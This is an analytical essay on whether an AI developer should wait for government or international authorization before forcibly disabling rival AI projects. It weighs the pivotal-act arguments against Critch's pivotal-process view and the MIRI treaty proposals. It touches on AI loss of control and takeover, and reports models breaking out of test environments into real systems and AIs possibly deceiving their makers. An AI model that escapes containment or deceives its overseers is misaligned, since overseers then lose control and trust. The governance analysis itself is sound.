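# Does insisting on legitimate authorization raise the risk of an AI catastrophe?

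## What is in dispute

Several companies say they want to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how foreign governments might react to that prospect, calls such systems powerful AI. Many AI researchers think powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe, including human extinction, if its makers lost control of it or somebody misused it. Some of them also think the first developer of a safe version could use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Writers on AI governance disagree about whether that developer should wait for permission. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have argued that the world's institutions are unlikely to act in time. Andrew Critch has argued that merely planning to act without those institutions increases the danger.

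Suppose a laboratory's staff believe their newest system could disable every rival AI project in the world within a week by breaking into the rivals' computers and wrecking their work. They trust their own system to follow instructions, but they don't trust their rivals' systems, and they think one of those is some months away from being dangerous. Asking their own government for permission would take months. Asking other governments would take longer and would reveal the system to them. The question is whether the laboratory should wait for permission before acting.

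Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, reported meeting at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first group with safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at human level across all cognitive domains) should shut down the other groups by force. Critch added that the leading companies of the time did not seem to share this view. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the motive "benevolent preemption". A developer that thinks its rivals are less careful sees value in reaching AGI first, beyond any profit, because it expects to spare the world their mistakes. The rivals may likewise think that this developer is the less careful one.

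One can object that the laboratory has no right to carry out its plan, or that the plan would have bad results. On the first objection, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) that good ends are not enough to justify power over other people. It also matters how that power is used and whether those who use it are entitled to it. But Lazar allows a rare exception for grave emergencies, in which unaccountable power may be the only way to achieve a sufficiently important end. So even someone who objects on grounds of legitimacy has to consider two questions of fact, whether the laboratory is in such an emergency and whether acting alone would get it out.

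The question about results is whether a catastrophe is less likely if developers keep to a rule of waiting for permission or if they act when they think best. The comparison has to start when other people learn of the policy, not when the laboratory decides whether to act, because rivals and governments may change what they do long before that decision.

### The terms

The *acute risk period* is the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe with AI and nothing reliably prevents it. Suppose four companies each have a system that can design a new pandemic virus, and one of them lets anybody use it. The acute risk period has begun, and it lasts until something makes such a release impossible or harmless. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where both Yudkowsky and Soares have worked. MIRI (2017) set out its strategy by reasoning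 backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would need a stable period to work out what it wants. Before that, somebody would have to end the acute risk period, most likely with the help of a limited AI system that did a small set of engineering tasks safely. MIRI put the steps in that order because it expected hurried, irreversible choices about the long-term future to go catastrophically wrong.

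A *stabilizing intervention* is a use of advanced AI meant to stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe with AI. This could include both helping inspectors find hidden computer chips and destroying the chips. The dispute is over forcible interventions, which Critch defines as those that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples are hacking into competitors' machines, sending tiny robots to destroy hardware, flooding the media with campaigns to get competitors shut down, and showing off a weapon in order to bargain.

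A *pivotal act* is a single large action by one actor that ends the acute risk period. The usual example is melting the world's graphics processors, which Yudkowsky offers to indicate scale, expressly not as a plan. The laboratory's week of sabotage would be a pivotal act if it worked and nobody could rebuild. If the rivals were back at work within the year, the laboratory would have carried out a stabilizing intervention, not a pivotal act, and would have made enemies without solving the problem. Critch's alternative, described in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), is a *pivotal process*, which reaches the same safe position through many acts by many people and institutions. He concedes that this requires more coordination. A treaty, a chip registry and a licensing law, each the work of different people, might together form a pivotal process.

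*Lead time* is how long the first developer of a capability has before others match it. If one company has an AI system in March that can break into nearly any computer network, and a competitor has one in September, the lead time is six months. Published estimates depend on who holds the lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, guess that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives estimates for different levels of political will. A leading company on its own has two to nine months to work on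 making its systems safe, the United States government could secure one to three years, and strong international cooperation could secure ten.

The laboratory could use up its lead while waiting for permission, because permission takes months and the lead is only months long. But Greenblatt's figures also show that backing from one or more governments lengthens the lead.

### Grades of authorization

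*Authorization*, or a *mandate*, is permission to act from a body that those affected widely accept as entitled to give it. Lazar's stricter standard requires that the authority to use power come from the community subject to that power, through democratic procedures. Acceptance is the more useful test for a question about consequences, because a rival government's response depends on whether it accepts the permission and hardly at all on whether the permission meets a philosopher's standard.

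The acceptance must still come from outside the actor. Lazar cites the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its content decisions. The Board often decides well and follows careful procedures, but its authority comes from Facebook's own decision to create it. A laboratory that appointed an ethics committee and got its approval would likewise lack authorization.

Beyond that point authorization comes in grades. The table applies them to the laboratory's week of sabotage.

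| Grade | Who has agreed | Who can still say that nobody asked them |
|---|---|---|
| None | The laboratory's own leaders | Everyone else, including their government |
| Approval after the fact | A government, court or council, once the action is over | Everyone, at the time of the action |
| National executive | A president or prime minister | The country's legislature and all other states |
| Legislature | One country's elected representatives | All other states |
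| Coalition of states | The member governments | States outside it, including any that host a target |
| Near-universal body | Nearly all states, for instance through a treaty | The few that stayed out |

So some people can consider an action authorized while others do not. Suppose the American president approves the sabotage. American officials may regard it as lawful, while members of Congress complain that the president bypassed them. The approval does not make the sabotage legitimate to people in Beijing, and may even alarm them more than sabotage by a rogue company would. Nor does it ease a fear that *Demonstrating Restraint* says foreign officials might have, that another state will gain a *decisive strategic advantage* and use it to threaten their country's survival. A state with this advantage can get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely.

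A coalition can give its members a mandate to act, but it cannot supply the consent of states outside it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts from an agreement between the United States and China. It lets any member state take "Protective Actions" against anyone credibly found to be building superintelligence in breach of its terms, including states that never joined. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The draft justifies attacking states that never accepted its rules by the right of self-defence, which does not require the target's consent. The draft would not help the laboratory in the opening case, because it empowers states and not companies.

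That treaty clause is also an example of *prior authorization*, which is permission granted in advance to act quickly if stated conditions are met. Under the draft, a state needs credible evidence, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. Outside emergencies, it must first try milder means such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop, at the outset or as soon as security permits. Other members can then complain that it misused the clause, so a strike authorized in advance would still face review afterwards. Karnofsky (2022), in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, imagines a looser arrangement in which an international AI agency relies mainly on "informal legitimacy", so that governments follow its advice by default. Congress might authorize the American executive beforehand to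 act on the agency's formal recommendations.

Approval after the fact differs from the other grades of authorization because it can guide the laboratory's choice only through the laboratory's guess about what the reviewers will say. If the rivals' data centres have already been destroyed, a refusal cannot restore them, although it may still lead to punishment.

Critch originally wrote of supporting "legitimate" global regulatory efforts, and a reader objected that the word blurs separate complaints into one. For example, calling a home-made COVID test in 2020 "illegitimate" suggests that it doesn't work, that the regulator hasn't approved it, and that the inventor's boss forbids it, without establishing any of these. Critch agreed and rewrote the sentence to refer to a broader base of consenting actors. The grades serve the same purpose, since they require a speaker to say who has consented.

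### What "insisting on authorization" can mean

Insisting on legitimate authorization can mean applying a rule at the moment of decision. Under this rule, a laboratory that has its AI system and could carry out the week of sabotage must not start until someone with the authority to approve the sabotage does so.

It can also mean a rule that applies years earlier, to what an organization plans and builds for. A laboratory that follows it does not design systems for attacking rivals, recruit people for that purpose, or make a forcible shutdown part of its strategy. Critch distinguishes the harm done by carrying out such an action from the harm done by intending it. He also treats whether the tools should exist as a separate question from who should prepare them, and he favours humanity having ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency but opposes AI companies being the ones to plan for it.

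Insisting on legitimate authorization can also mean a norm that outsiders enforce, with governments or other companies penalizing anybody who acts without a mandate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, discusses a related arrangement called a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, in which states deter one another's dangerous AI projects by being ready to sabotage them. Such a regime could arise without an explicit agreement, though the paper gives reasons to want one. Without an agreement, the enforcers would have no mandate except from their own governments, which fits poorly with enforcing a rule that requires mandates.

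An organization can keep one of these commitments and break another. It might build the sabotage system but sincerely promise to ask before using it, or never plan for sabotage and then improvise in a panic.

The effect on risk can differ too, mainly because of the *anticipation effect*, the change in other actors' behaviour when they expect an unauthorized intervention, before any takes place. In an invented example, once the moment to intervene has come, acting at once leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe and waiting for authorization leaves 15%. At that moment, the rule of waiting raises the risk by ten percentage points. But rivals' expectations also affect the risk in the years before. If they expect the laboratory to wait, there is a 5% chance that somebody causes a catastrophe in those years. If they expect it to act without authorization, they hurry and cut their testing, and the chance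 is 20%. The total risk is then about 19% with the rule and 24% without it, so the rule lowers the risk. If the rivals' fear raises the early risk only to 10% and the later risks stay the same, the total without the rule is about 15%, and the rule increases the risk.

The example assumes that rivals believe the laboratory will follow its policy. Rivals would find it hard to check a promise about what the laboratory will do at the moment of decision. There is more evidence of what it builds, such as its hiring and what former employees say. If a norm is enforced, rivals do not need to trust the laboratory, but they do need to trust the enforcers.

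*Backlash* is retaliation, seizure, non-cooperation or faster rival development in response to an unauthorized action. The *unilateralist's curse* arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, because the most over-optimistic one then tends to decide for all. The laboratory's staff believe that their system would work, that it is safe and that the rivals are close, but they may be wrong. If five laboratories could each do the same, the one that goes first is likely to be the one that has overrated its own system the most. A rule that applies at the moment of decision requires a second opinion before the laboratory acts, although the outside body that gives it can also be mistaken.

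### Why AI makes the question sharp

People have argued about acting without a mandate for as long as there have been preventive wars. One difference with AI is how few people and organizations are involved. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at top AI companies at around 5,000, and they cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. Frontier systems also need thousands of specialized chips. A handful of organizations could therefore be in the laboratory's position, and they might need to stop only a few targets.

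Governments may also have little time to judge an unfamiliar danger. Scher and colleagues think that if AI systems take over AI research, the step to substantially superhuman systems could take between months and a few years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the risk of miscalculation could be particularly great in a crisis where policymakers must decide under time pressure while coping with huge streams of AI-generated data. States have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. According to the paper, they probably would not readily do so here, partly because officials may dismiss the idea as science fiction until late in the process.

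Some of the outcomes may be permanent. Nobody could correct the error if an AI system escaped control and disempowered humanity, or if a state or company gained a lasting decisive advantage. The laboratory could cause the loss of control by waiting too long or by trusting its own system too much. If it succeeds, it could instead give a state or company that lasting advantage.

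## The argument that waiting for permission raises the risk

The fear of waiting too long got its best-known statement in 2022, when Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone. A few items on the list concern rivals and timing more than the difficulty of making AI safe. Soares wrote separately that year about what a small group should do if it found itself able to prevent the catastrophe. Together they give this argument:

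1. Soon after one developer can build an AI system capable of destroying the world, several others can too.
2. A single unsafe project among them is enough to cause the catastrophe.
3. An AI system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop the others.
4. Governments and other institutions will not stop them in time.
5. The first developer has a system strong enough to stop the others and safe enough to use.
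6. So the first developer must act before the others catch up, with or without permission.

Neither man expected any developer to have such a safe system. Soares thought that developers would most likely fail at alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) and destroy everyone. So the argument is only about what a developer should do if it somehow gets a system that is both very powerful and safe.

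Yudkowsky set a low bar for "safe". He wrote that he would accept a system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people while it did the job. That makes sense if catastrophe is nearly certain otherwise. But Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and someone who shares that estimate has little reason to accept Yudkowsky's risk.

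### How fast rivals catch up, and what one of them could do

Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them, so weaker and weaker actors can do what only the strongest could before. If all the big companies held back, they would only postpone the danger. Removing it would require a complete worldwide halt to hardware and software progress. Current estimates put companies' leads at months, which fits this part of the argument well.

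But a short lead also makes the plan harder to carry out. A company six months ahead faces rivals whose AI systems are about as good as its own were six months ago, and those systems can guard networks and spot attacks. For the leader to overpower everyone, its AI must improve so much in six months that the rivals' defences can't stop it.

Yudkowsky expects jumps of that kind, but Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who pioneered training AI from human feedback, does not. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list, he argued that AI systems will get better at improving themselves only gradually. He expects that before any system can overpower humanity with molecular machines, other systems will have either transformed human research or killed people in more ordinary ways.

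If Christiano is right, a developer with a short lead has reason to hurry but probably lacks the power to act, while one with a long lead might have the power but would also have time to ask for authorization. The argument therefore works only if capability jumps suddenly and rivals are about to make the same jump. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, found no clear reason in the book to expect a clean break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and systems too powerful to stop. Perhaps Yudkowsky and Soares assume that machine intelligence will shoot past some threshold, as human intelligence shot past that of chimpanzees, but Kraus called this far from certain.

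Whether one unsafe project is enough to cause a catastrophe depends on what other AI systems and defenses exist by then. Yudkowsky argues that nobody gets a second try, because a sufficiently powerful system with the wrong goals would leave no survivors to learn from the mistake. Kraus replies that such a system might have to get past billions of people and perhaps billions of capable AI agents opposed to any single agent taking over. Biology laboratories and AI companies could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could monitor other models for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer the other AI agents either, so those agents might cooperate with each other and exclude humanity.

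Developers and governments can build most of these defences openly, without attacking anybody. If the defences hold, people survive the damage from a rival's unsafe system, and waiting for permission adds much less risk than the argument implies.

### What "burn all GPUs" was for

Yudkowsky's most disputed claim is that no mild action would be enough to stop others from building a catastrophic AI. He compared a harmless AI system to a sponge, which is safe, but owning one doesn't prevent Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later. He argued that if a weak system could stop them, people should be able to stop them today without AI, and they can't. He concluded that any system able to stop every rival is powerful enough to be dangerous itself.

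Yudkowsky used "burn all GPUs" to gauge that power. GPUs are graphics processors, the chips on which companies train and run most large AI models. An AI would design microscopic machines that find and melt these chips all over the Earth. Yudkowsky said he did not advocate this, and called it a mild overestimate of what the real task would require. He thought machines loose in the open environment would be needlessly hard to make safe. He also thought that any act that would work was one people would find unacceptable to discuss, so he picked one he could disown when they took offence. He used the example mainly to test proposed methods for making AI safe, by asking whether they would work on a system that could do something this large.

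Yudkowsky told one reader that he could see an easier act than melting GPUs, but he did not describe it. He may have had good reasons for secrecy. Still, outsiders cannot judge whether a suitable act exists if the only published example is one he rejects.

Christiano thought the search for a single decisive act was a mistake. Developers with safe AI could use it to speed up alignment research and to demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous. They could also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might use to grow explosively. One can read free energy as easy opportunities, such as badly defended computers or profitable work that nobody has automated. If safe AI systems have already patched the computers and taken the work, a rogue system has fewer ways to grow. None of these measures has to be decisive, because four independent measures that each halved the remaining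 risk would leave about 6% of the original risk.

Christiano acknowledged that he stated this mostly without argument, and much of it depends on other people. Better alignment research helps only if careless developers adopt it, and a demonstration helps only if its audience acts on it. Yudkowsky was worried about the company that ignores both. But patched computers hinder a rogue system whether or not its developer cooperates. The system would have to be more capable before it could do irreparable harm, which leaves more time to ask for permission.

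### Would institutions act?

Soares agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration ought to steer the arrival of AGI, but he saw none and expected little from design by committee. He therefore thought the job would fall to whoever happened to be in a position to do it. Others with the same view pointed out that governments had not even banned research that makes viruses more dangerous.

Christiano agreed with much of this argument. He didn't expect a strong consensus about the danger until AI systems already posed a serious risk each year, and he thought the world's response might be useless even then. In 2019 he thought the chance that humanity would rise to a new challenge of this size was 50-50, and COVID made him less confident.

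Christiano still preferred ordinary politics. Strict limits on powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thought them much more likely than human survival was on Yudkowsky's own estimates. Preferring to rely on overwhelming force, which existing states would see as a threat to their survival, requires extreme confidence about how politics will go. Christiano did not think Yudkowsky knew enough about government to be that confident.

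Since 2022 it has become harder to predict flatly that institutions will not act, though nobody has shown that they will act in time. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* described talks with policymakers as more productive than a year earlier, but said world leaders were still a long way from coordinating a response. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a gridlocked Congress and a Trump administration that had only just come around to the idea of AI safety. Later in 2026, MIRI wrote that AI chief executives and over a thousand employees had called for a potential slowdown.

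Kraus suggested that job losses, deepfake scams and bioterrorism incidents could bring about such a change by alarming the public well before anybody builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity is bad at responding to shocks, a claim Kraus thought would take a separate book to assess.

The argument also conflates failing to stop every dangerous project on Earth with failing to approve one developer's plan. Stopping every project takes treaties, inspectors and years of work, whereas approving one plan takes a decision by a president. A government much too slow to negotiate the treaties might make that decision in weeks, so asking could be worthwhile even if governments will never solve the problem themselves.

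Yudkowsky would answer that officials would refuse. He wrote in 2022 that he did not see any of the big laboratories' owners or local governments knowingly going along with a pivotal act. A laboratory can test this prediction by showing officials the evidence, but doing so would reveal its system.

### The day after

One commenter on Critch's 2022 essay asked what the team is supposed to do after it has melted every GPU on Earth. Every government would regard the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories and carry on in a more hostile world than before. The team would therefore have to hold off every army and prevent the rebuilding for as long as the danger lasted, which comes close to becoming a world government. A single limited act was attractive because it demanded much less of an AI than full alignment, but an AI that can safely defeat or control every state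 may be hardly easier to build than a fully aligned one.

Others in the discussion suggested ways around this. AI-written propaganda might keep governments from turning hostile, or tiny machines might stay in the environment and destroy each new GPU. The critic replied that propaganda on that scale was itself a way of ruling the world, and that people would get around the machines' definition of a GPU.

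Yudkowsky, answering a similar question elsewhere, thought that machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. But he said he did not see how anyone would realistically get into that position, even with the alignment problem solved. The least implausible route he could name was for Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, to form a closed-off team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. The questioner doubted that such a small state could keep the system when every major power would want to seize it. A pact with Singapore would also be a form of authorization, though a narrow one.

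Preparing the act might take longer than asking for permission. One commenter who had built hardware and software estimated that finding a solution is less than 1% of the engineering effort. A team that wanted microscopic machines would first have to build new kinds of factories. Standard electronic parts normally took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and some took a year during the chip shortage at the time. The team would then spend months or years finding out why the machines didn't work, and rivals would notice.

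A cyberattack needs no new factory, but the commenter pointed out that Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to wreck Iranian centrifuges, destroyed perhaps a tenth of them even with state backing and a single known target. AI companies also keep backups off the network and spare chips in storage.

AI has since made hacking much easier. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, noted that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown it could find critical vulnerabilities in every operating system and browser. That answers part of the objection, but software flaws don't give anyone access to chips in a warehouse or a way to stop factories from making more. The laboratory's week of sabotage might well be feasible now, but it would achieve only a delay.

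### Wentworth's odds and Alexander's distinction

The same discussion of Critch's essay produced two stronger defences of acting alone. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that Critch had listed the problems caused by planning a unilateral act without comparing it to the alternative. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act and ignoring the effects of intending it. Wentworth replied that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of carrying one out by multiple orders of magnitude, even after accounting for how others react to the intention, and that this outweighs everything else.

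Wentworth gave no calculation for the estimate. "Multiple orders of magnitude" means the unilateral route is at least a hundred times as likely to work as the joint one. Since no probability exceeds 100%, the joint route can have at most a 1% chance. If the unilateral route has a 10% chance, the joint one has 0.1% or less. Anyone who thinks governments have at least a 5% chance of ending the danger together has to reject the estimate.

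It also leaves out what happens when an attempt fails. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of success, and a failed attempt frightens people enough to cut humanity's chance of surviving some other way by two fifths. The attempt then raises the overall chance of survival from 1% to about 10.5% if humanity's prospects were that poor without it, but lowers the chance from 50% to 37% if they were better. So the attempt could be a mistake even if Wentworth is right about the odds of success.

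One participant defended acting alone by comparing it to releasing a hypothetical harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. Governments would take a decade or more to approve and distribute it, and people would die of viral diseases all that time, so the participant argued that one ought to release it without waiting. The comparison clearly shows the harm that delay can do. But it depends on the virus being as safe and effective as described, which the approval process is meant to check.

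Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act is probably a bad idea. But he thought the case was different for a developer that happens to become able to destroy all competing AI projects. That developer has learned that its AI became very powerful very fast, that its rivals are probably close behind, and that existing regulation was too weak to stop even its own project. He thought these facts should make the developer more worried about waiting.

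Alexander wanted a norm that good people should take power if they stumble on the opportunity. He did not expect this to speed up a race, because he thought that bad people would seize power whatever the norm was, and that good people should be equally happy for any other good developer to get there first.

Another commenter pointed out that a developer might get this ability from an AI that spent a month finding a few software bugs, which would not be evidence of very fast progress. The norm also removes the years of deliberate preparation that might alarm rivals, but if it became widely known, rivals would have to expect any leading laboratory to attack once it could. A laboratory that had never prepared would also be improvising an attack on the whole industry with a system it had never tried on anything similar.

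Alexander worried about a team acting before it was sure of its own AI. He thought teams could handle this by weighing the pros and cons in the usual way, and asked whether there was any reason to think they would be systematically biased. The unilateralist's curse is one such reason, and it arises even if each team's errors are random.

### Giving the power back

Soares also answered the charge that a few people would be seizing everyone's future. He agreed that no small group should decide how the future goes, and that it would be a tragedy for any society to fix its current morals permanently, as it would have been for the Romans. His solution follows the same order as MIRI's 2017 strategy. The group first ends the immediate danger, then leaves all other lasting decisions to some wider process in which people can take their time and change their minds.

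He gave several reasons to expect the group to give up power. Solving alignment takes competence and sanity, which he thought tend to go with a willingness to give it up. Most people, on reflection, would rather leave room for moral growth. All the serious alignment researchers he knew of were already trying to avoid leaving their own mark on the future.

These are mostly reasons to trust particular people, and a stranger in another country can't check them. Those people may not be in charge, either. Yudkowsky wrote in 2026 that if Hassabis tried to shut down DeepMind, he would lose his job to someone else. Presumably the same could happen to a laboratory head who tried to give up control of the world's most powerful technology. In 2017 MIRI listed "trustworthy command" among the things a project would need, along with strong security and a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety.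 It did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

MIRI also wanted the AI to have no more capability than the task required, mainly because extra capability makes alignment harder. This limit would also make the system harder to abuse. But the task is to disarm every rival in the world, and Christiano observed that the power to do that is also the power to dictate a new world order. The promise also has no deadline, and as long as other people could rebuild, the group would have a reason to stay in control for another year.

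To make the promise believable, the developer would have to bind itself before it acts. It could name the body that will take over and when, let inspectors from several countries examine the system, and divide the controls so that the system stops working unless outsiders keep agreeing to its use. Most of these steps require telling outsiders what it has and what it plans to do with it, so a developer that relies on surprise can offer only its word. A developer that does tell outsiders, and wins their agreement to take part, has already obtained a good deal of authorization.

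### Getting ahead in order to slow down

Many people who would never sabotage a rival accept a milder form of the argument. If a careful laboratory reaches dangerous AI first, it can use its lead for safety work. With a six-month lead, it could pause capability work for five months and still be ahead. It would not have to attack anyone or get any permission beyond what the law already requires.

Fortune (2026) described the theory behind this approach in a report on Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. The theory is that no rival will act as responsibly, so the careful company has the best chance of working out how to build extremely powerful AI safely. The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, prompted the report. According to PBS, Coxon said both companies cared more about beating each other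 and foreign competitors than about safety. Two current Anthropic employees, including its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly confirmed some of his claims.

Coxon's account is one insider's judgment, but it concerns the point the plan depends on. A lead lowers the risk only if the company uses it to work on safety, and the rivalry that produces the lead also makes it hard to give up. PBS reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI announced that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. This also counts against the theory, because the more careful company, if either was more careful, had not avoided this kind of failure.

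The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Yudkowsky ranks the people who run OpenAI below those at other AI companies, and ranks some of Anthropic's staff above them. He thinks this makes no difference and that the law should treat all the companies alike. This follows from his 2022 argument that once the careful company has used up its six months, the next company arrives, and the careful company has done nothing to stop it. The pause is only a postponement unless it produces something the other companies will adopt or gives governments time to act.

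Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a version for states in 2024. A coalition of democracies would take a clear lead by building quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would then use its military superiority and an offer to share AI's benefits to bring in other countries. Elected governments can authorize such a policy, whereas the laboratory in the opening case cannot authorize itself. But the states that the coalition aims to outpace have not agreed to the policy. Scher and colleagues discuss plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents" as an alternative to their own treaty. They reject every plan that continues towards superintelligence, arguing that nobody, in a democracy or elsewhere, knows how to align it.

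The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants the slowdown without the single leader. Axios reports that in a July 2026 essay the group called for a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence to 2040, while several companies in several countries advance slowly. The companies would disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, said it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that would probably not listen. If the audience doesn't listen, the plan will fail in the way Soares predicted institutions in general would.

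An even gentler idea is for the developer of a safe and very powerful system to have it show what it could do, explain the danger and then switch itself off, without harming anyone. The developer would then have no power to hand back. The plan would depend on the public deciding in time whether to regulate the next developer.

### The turn to an international halt

Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI now focus on getting governments to agree to a halt. MIRI explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it made this shift because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI dates the draft treaty, a research agenda for an "Off Switch", and Yudkowsky and Soares's book to 2025.

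Both changes weaken the 2022 argument. If nobody solves alignment in time, no developer will have a safe system it can use to stop the others, and a laboratory that thinks it has one is probably wrong. If governments might agree to a halt, asking them is no longer pointless. Hope in governments is still modest, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

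Yudkowsky went further in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he published in April 2026 after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He argued that unlawful violence cannot prevent extinction. If one company collapses, others buy the chips it would have bought. If one researcher disappears, somebody else makes a different discovery a few months later, and progress continues. An AI running in a data centre in Iceland could kill people everywhere, so a ban has to be global, and only states can enforce a global ban. As a precedent, he cited the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite hating each other.

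This concedes less than it may seem to, because Yudkowsky's objection to attacking a single company or person is that everyone else carries on. That objection doesn't apply to a pivotal act, which by definition stops everyone. He also still believes that one project anywhere can kill everybody and that partial measures fail, and he still accepts force. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have the allied powers warn it to shut the site down, and destroy the site with conventional weapons if it refused. MIRI could consistently support the treaty and also believe that, without one, a developer with a truly safe system should not wait for permission.

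Another of Yudkowsky's reasons does count against a laboratory that acts alone. He thinks people can live with force that comes from a short list of known sources, under rules they can learn, because they can predict and avoid it. One reader objected that states are not always predictable, and that force can follow known rules without coming from a state. But people could not predict or avoid a secret plan to wreck every rival's computers, whoever made it. Yudkowsky wrote that force from outside the law would "just scare and offend people", and they would be right to be scared.

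## The argument that acting without permission raises the risk

Critch opposes pivotal acts because he thinks a developer does harm from the day it adopts a plan to shut down other AGI projects by force, years before anyone could carry the plan out and even if the developer never acts. He accepts much of the argument for pivotal acts, including that AGI could cause human extinction and that one project will probably build an unsafe system if the world lets them all keep running.

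### The harm done by planning

Such a developer has to hire people who will go along with the plan. People who are comfortable attacking other companies tend to distrust those companies, and Critch predicts in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that they will find it hard to work with outsiders in good faith. Other institutions will notice and stop helping. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw in its AI, it may not find anyone outside who is willing to check the repair.

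The distrust then spreads within the team itself. In a team of ten everyone knows everyone, but a team of several hundred includes strangers, and people keep leaving for other companies or arriving from them. Someone who suggests sharing safety research with a competitor may start to look disloyal. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch describes a chief executive's worry that engineers who would break into other companies for the greater good might one day turn against their own employer for the same reason and slip out with a thumb drive.

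Rivals can learn of the plan from people who change jobs. They then have reason to fear that an attack on hardware will destroy their property or even injure them by accident. They could also lose any influence over how AGI turns out, including the chance to try their own ideas for making it safe. Critch expects them to grow desperate, take more risks, and try to carry out a pivotal act of their own first.

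By the time the system works, the staff have spent years preparing to use it, and they know that competitors may soon defend themselves or shut the project down. Critch expects strong pressure to act at once. The team may then have less time to check whether its AI is safe than if it had never frightened anyone.

Critch gave no data for these predictions, and some of them depend on circumstances. If the team keeps its plan secret, rivals can't react to it, though the team will still be full of people who want to use the system. Fear may also do little to speed up a company that already spends every dollar it can raise on reaching AGI first, for profit. But a frightened company could still cut its testing or start planning an attack, and either would raise the risk even if AGI arrived no sooner.

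The harm of acting is separate from the harm of planning to act. A laboratory that prepares for five years to destroy its rivals' data centres and then backs out has frightened everyone without preventing anything. If another laboratory never plans an attack, but discovers that its AI could carry one out and attacks four days later, nobody has time to fear it. It has still used an AI to attack other people's property when, as Critch points out, the AI might be deceiving its makers, and it risks retaliation. Most of Critch's argument counts against the laboratory that planned. His only objection to the one that improvised is the danger of the attack itself, which somebody who thinks extinction is otherwise nearly certain might accept.

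### Why states would feel threatened

Christiano's objection concerns governments more than rival companies. Yudkowsky imagined a developer using overwhelming force for a limited purpose, such as restricting who can have powerful computers. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that existing states would correctly see this force as a threat to their existence.

Explaining the developer's plan may not reassure other states, because their fear could be well founded. Yudkowsky himself thought that machines able to melt every GPU could probably melt other things, which might include the chips in radar stations and missile submarines. Even if the developer has no interest in those targets, a defence ministry has to prepare for what the weapon can do, because the developer's intentions and leadership can change.

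Governments might also doubt the intentions of a team that acted without permission. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk developed around a combination of beliefs that few people share, including that the far future matters overwhelmingly and that humans should be able to become something beyond human. They also warn of "response risk", the chance that a response to an existential risk does more harm than good. Many people who worry about AI hold none of these beliefs, but outsiders couldn't know which beliefs guided a secretive team that had just disarmed the world.

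Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly and effectively governments would respond. In the same essay, he feared that the world might respond to AI itself in a totally unproductive way. These views seem to conflict, but states have much more practice at defeating people who threaten them than at negotiating a worldwide limit on computing. They have police, spies and soldiers for that purpose, and a developer's own government could arrest its staff in a morning. A government could easily fail to control AI and still stop a laboratory that tried to control it by force.

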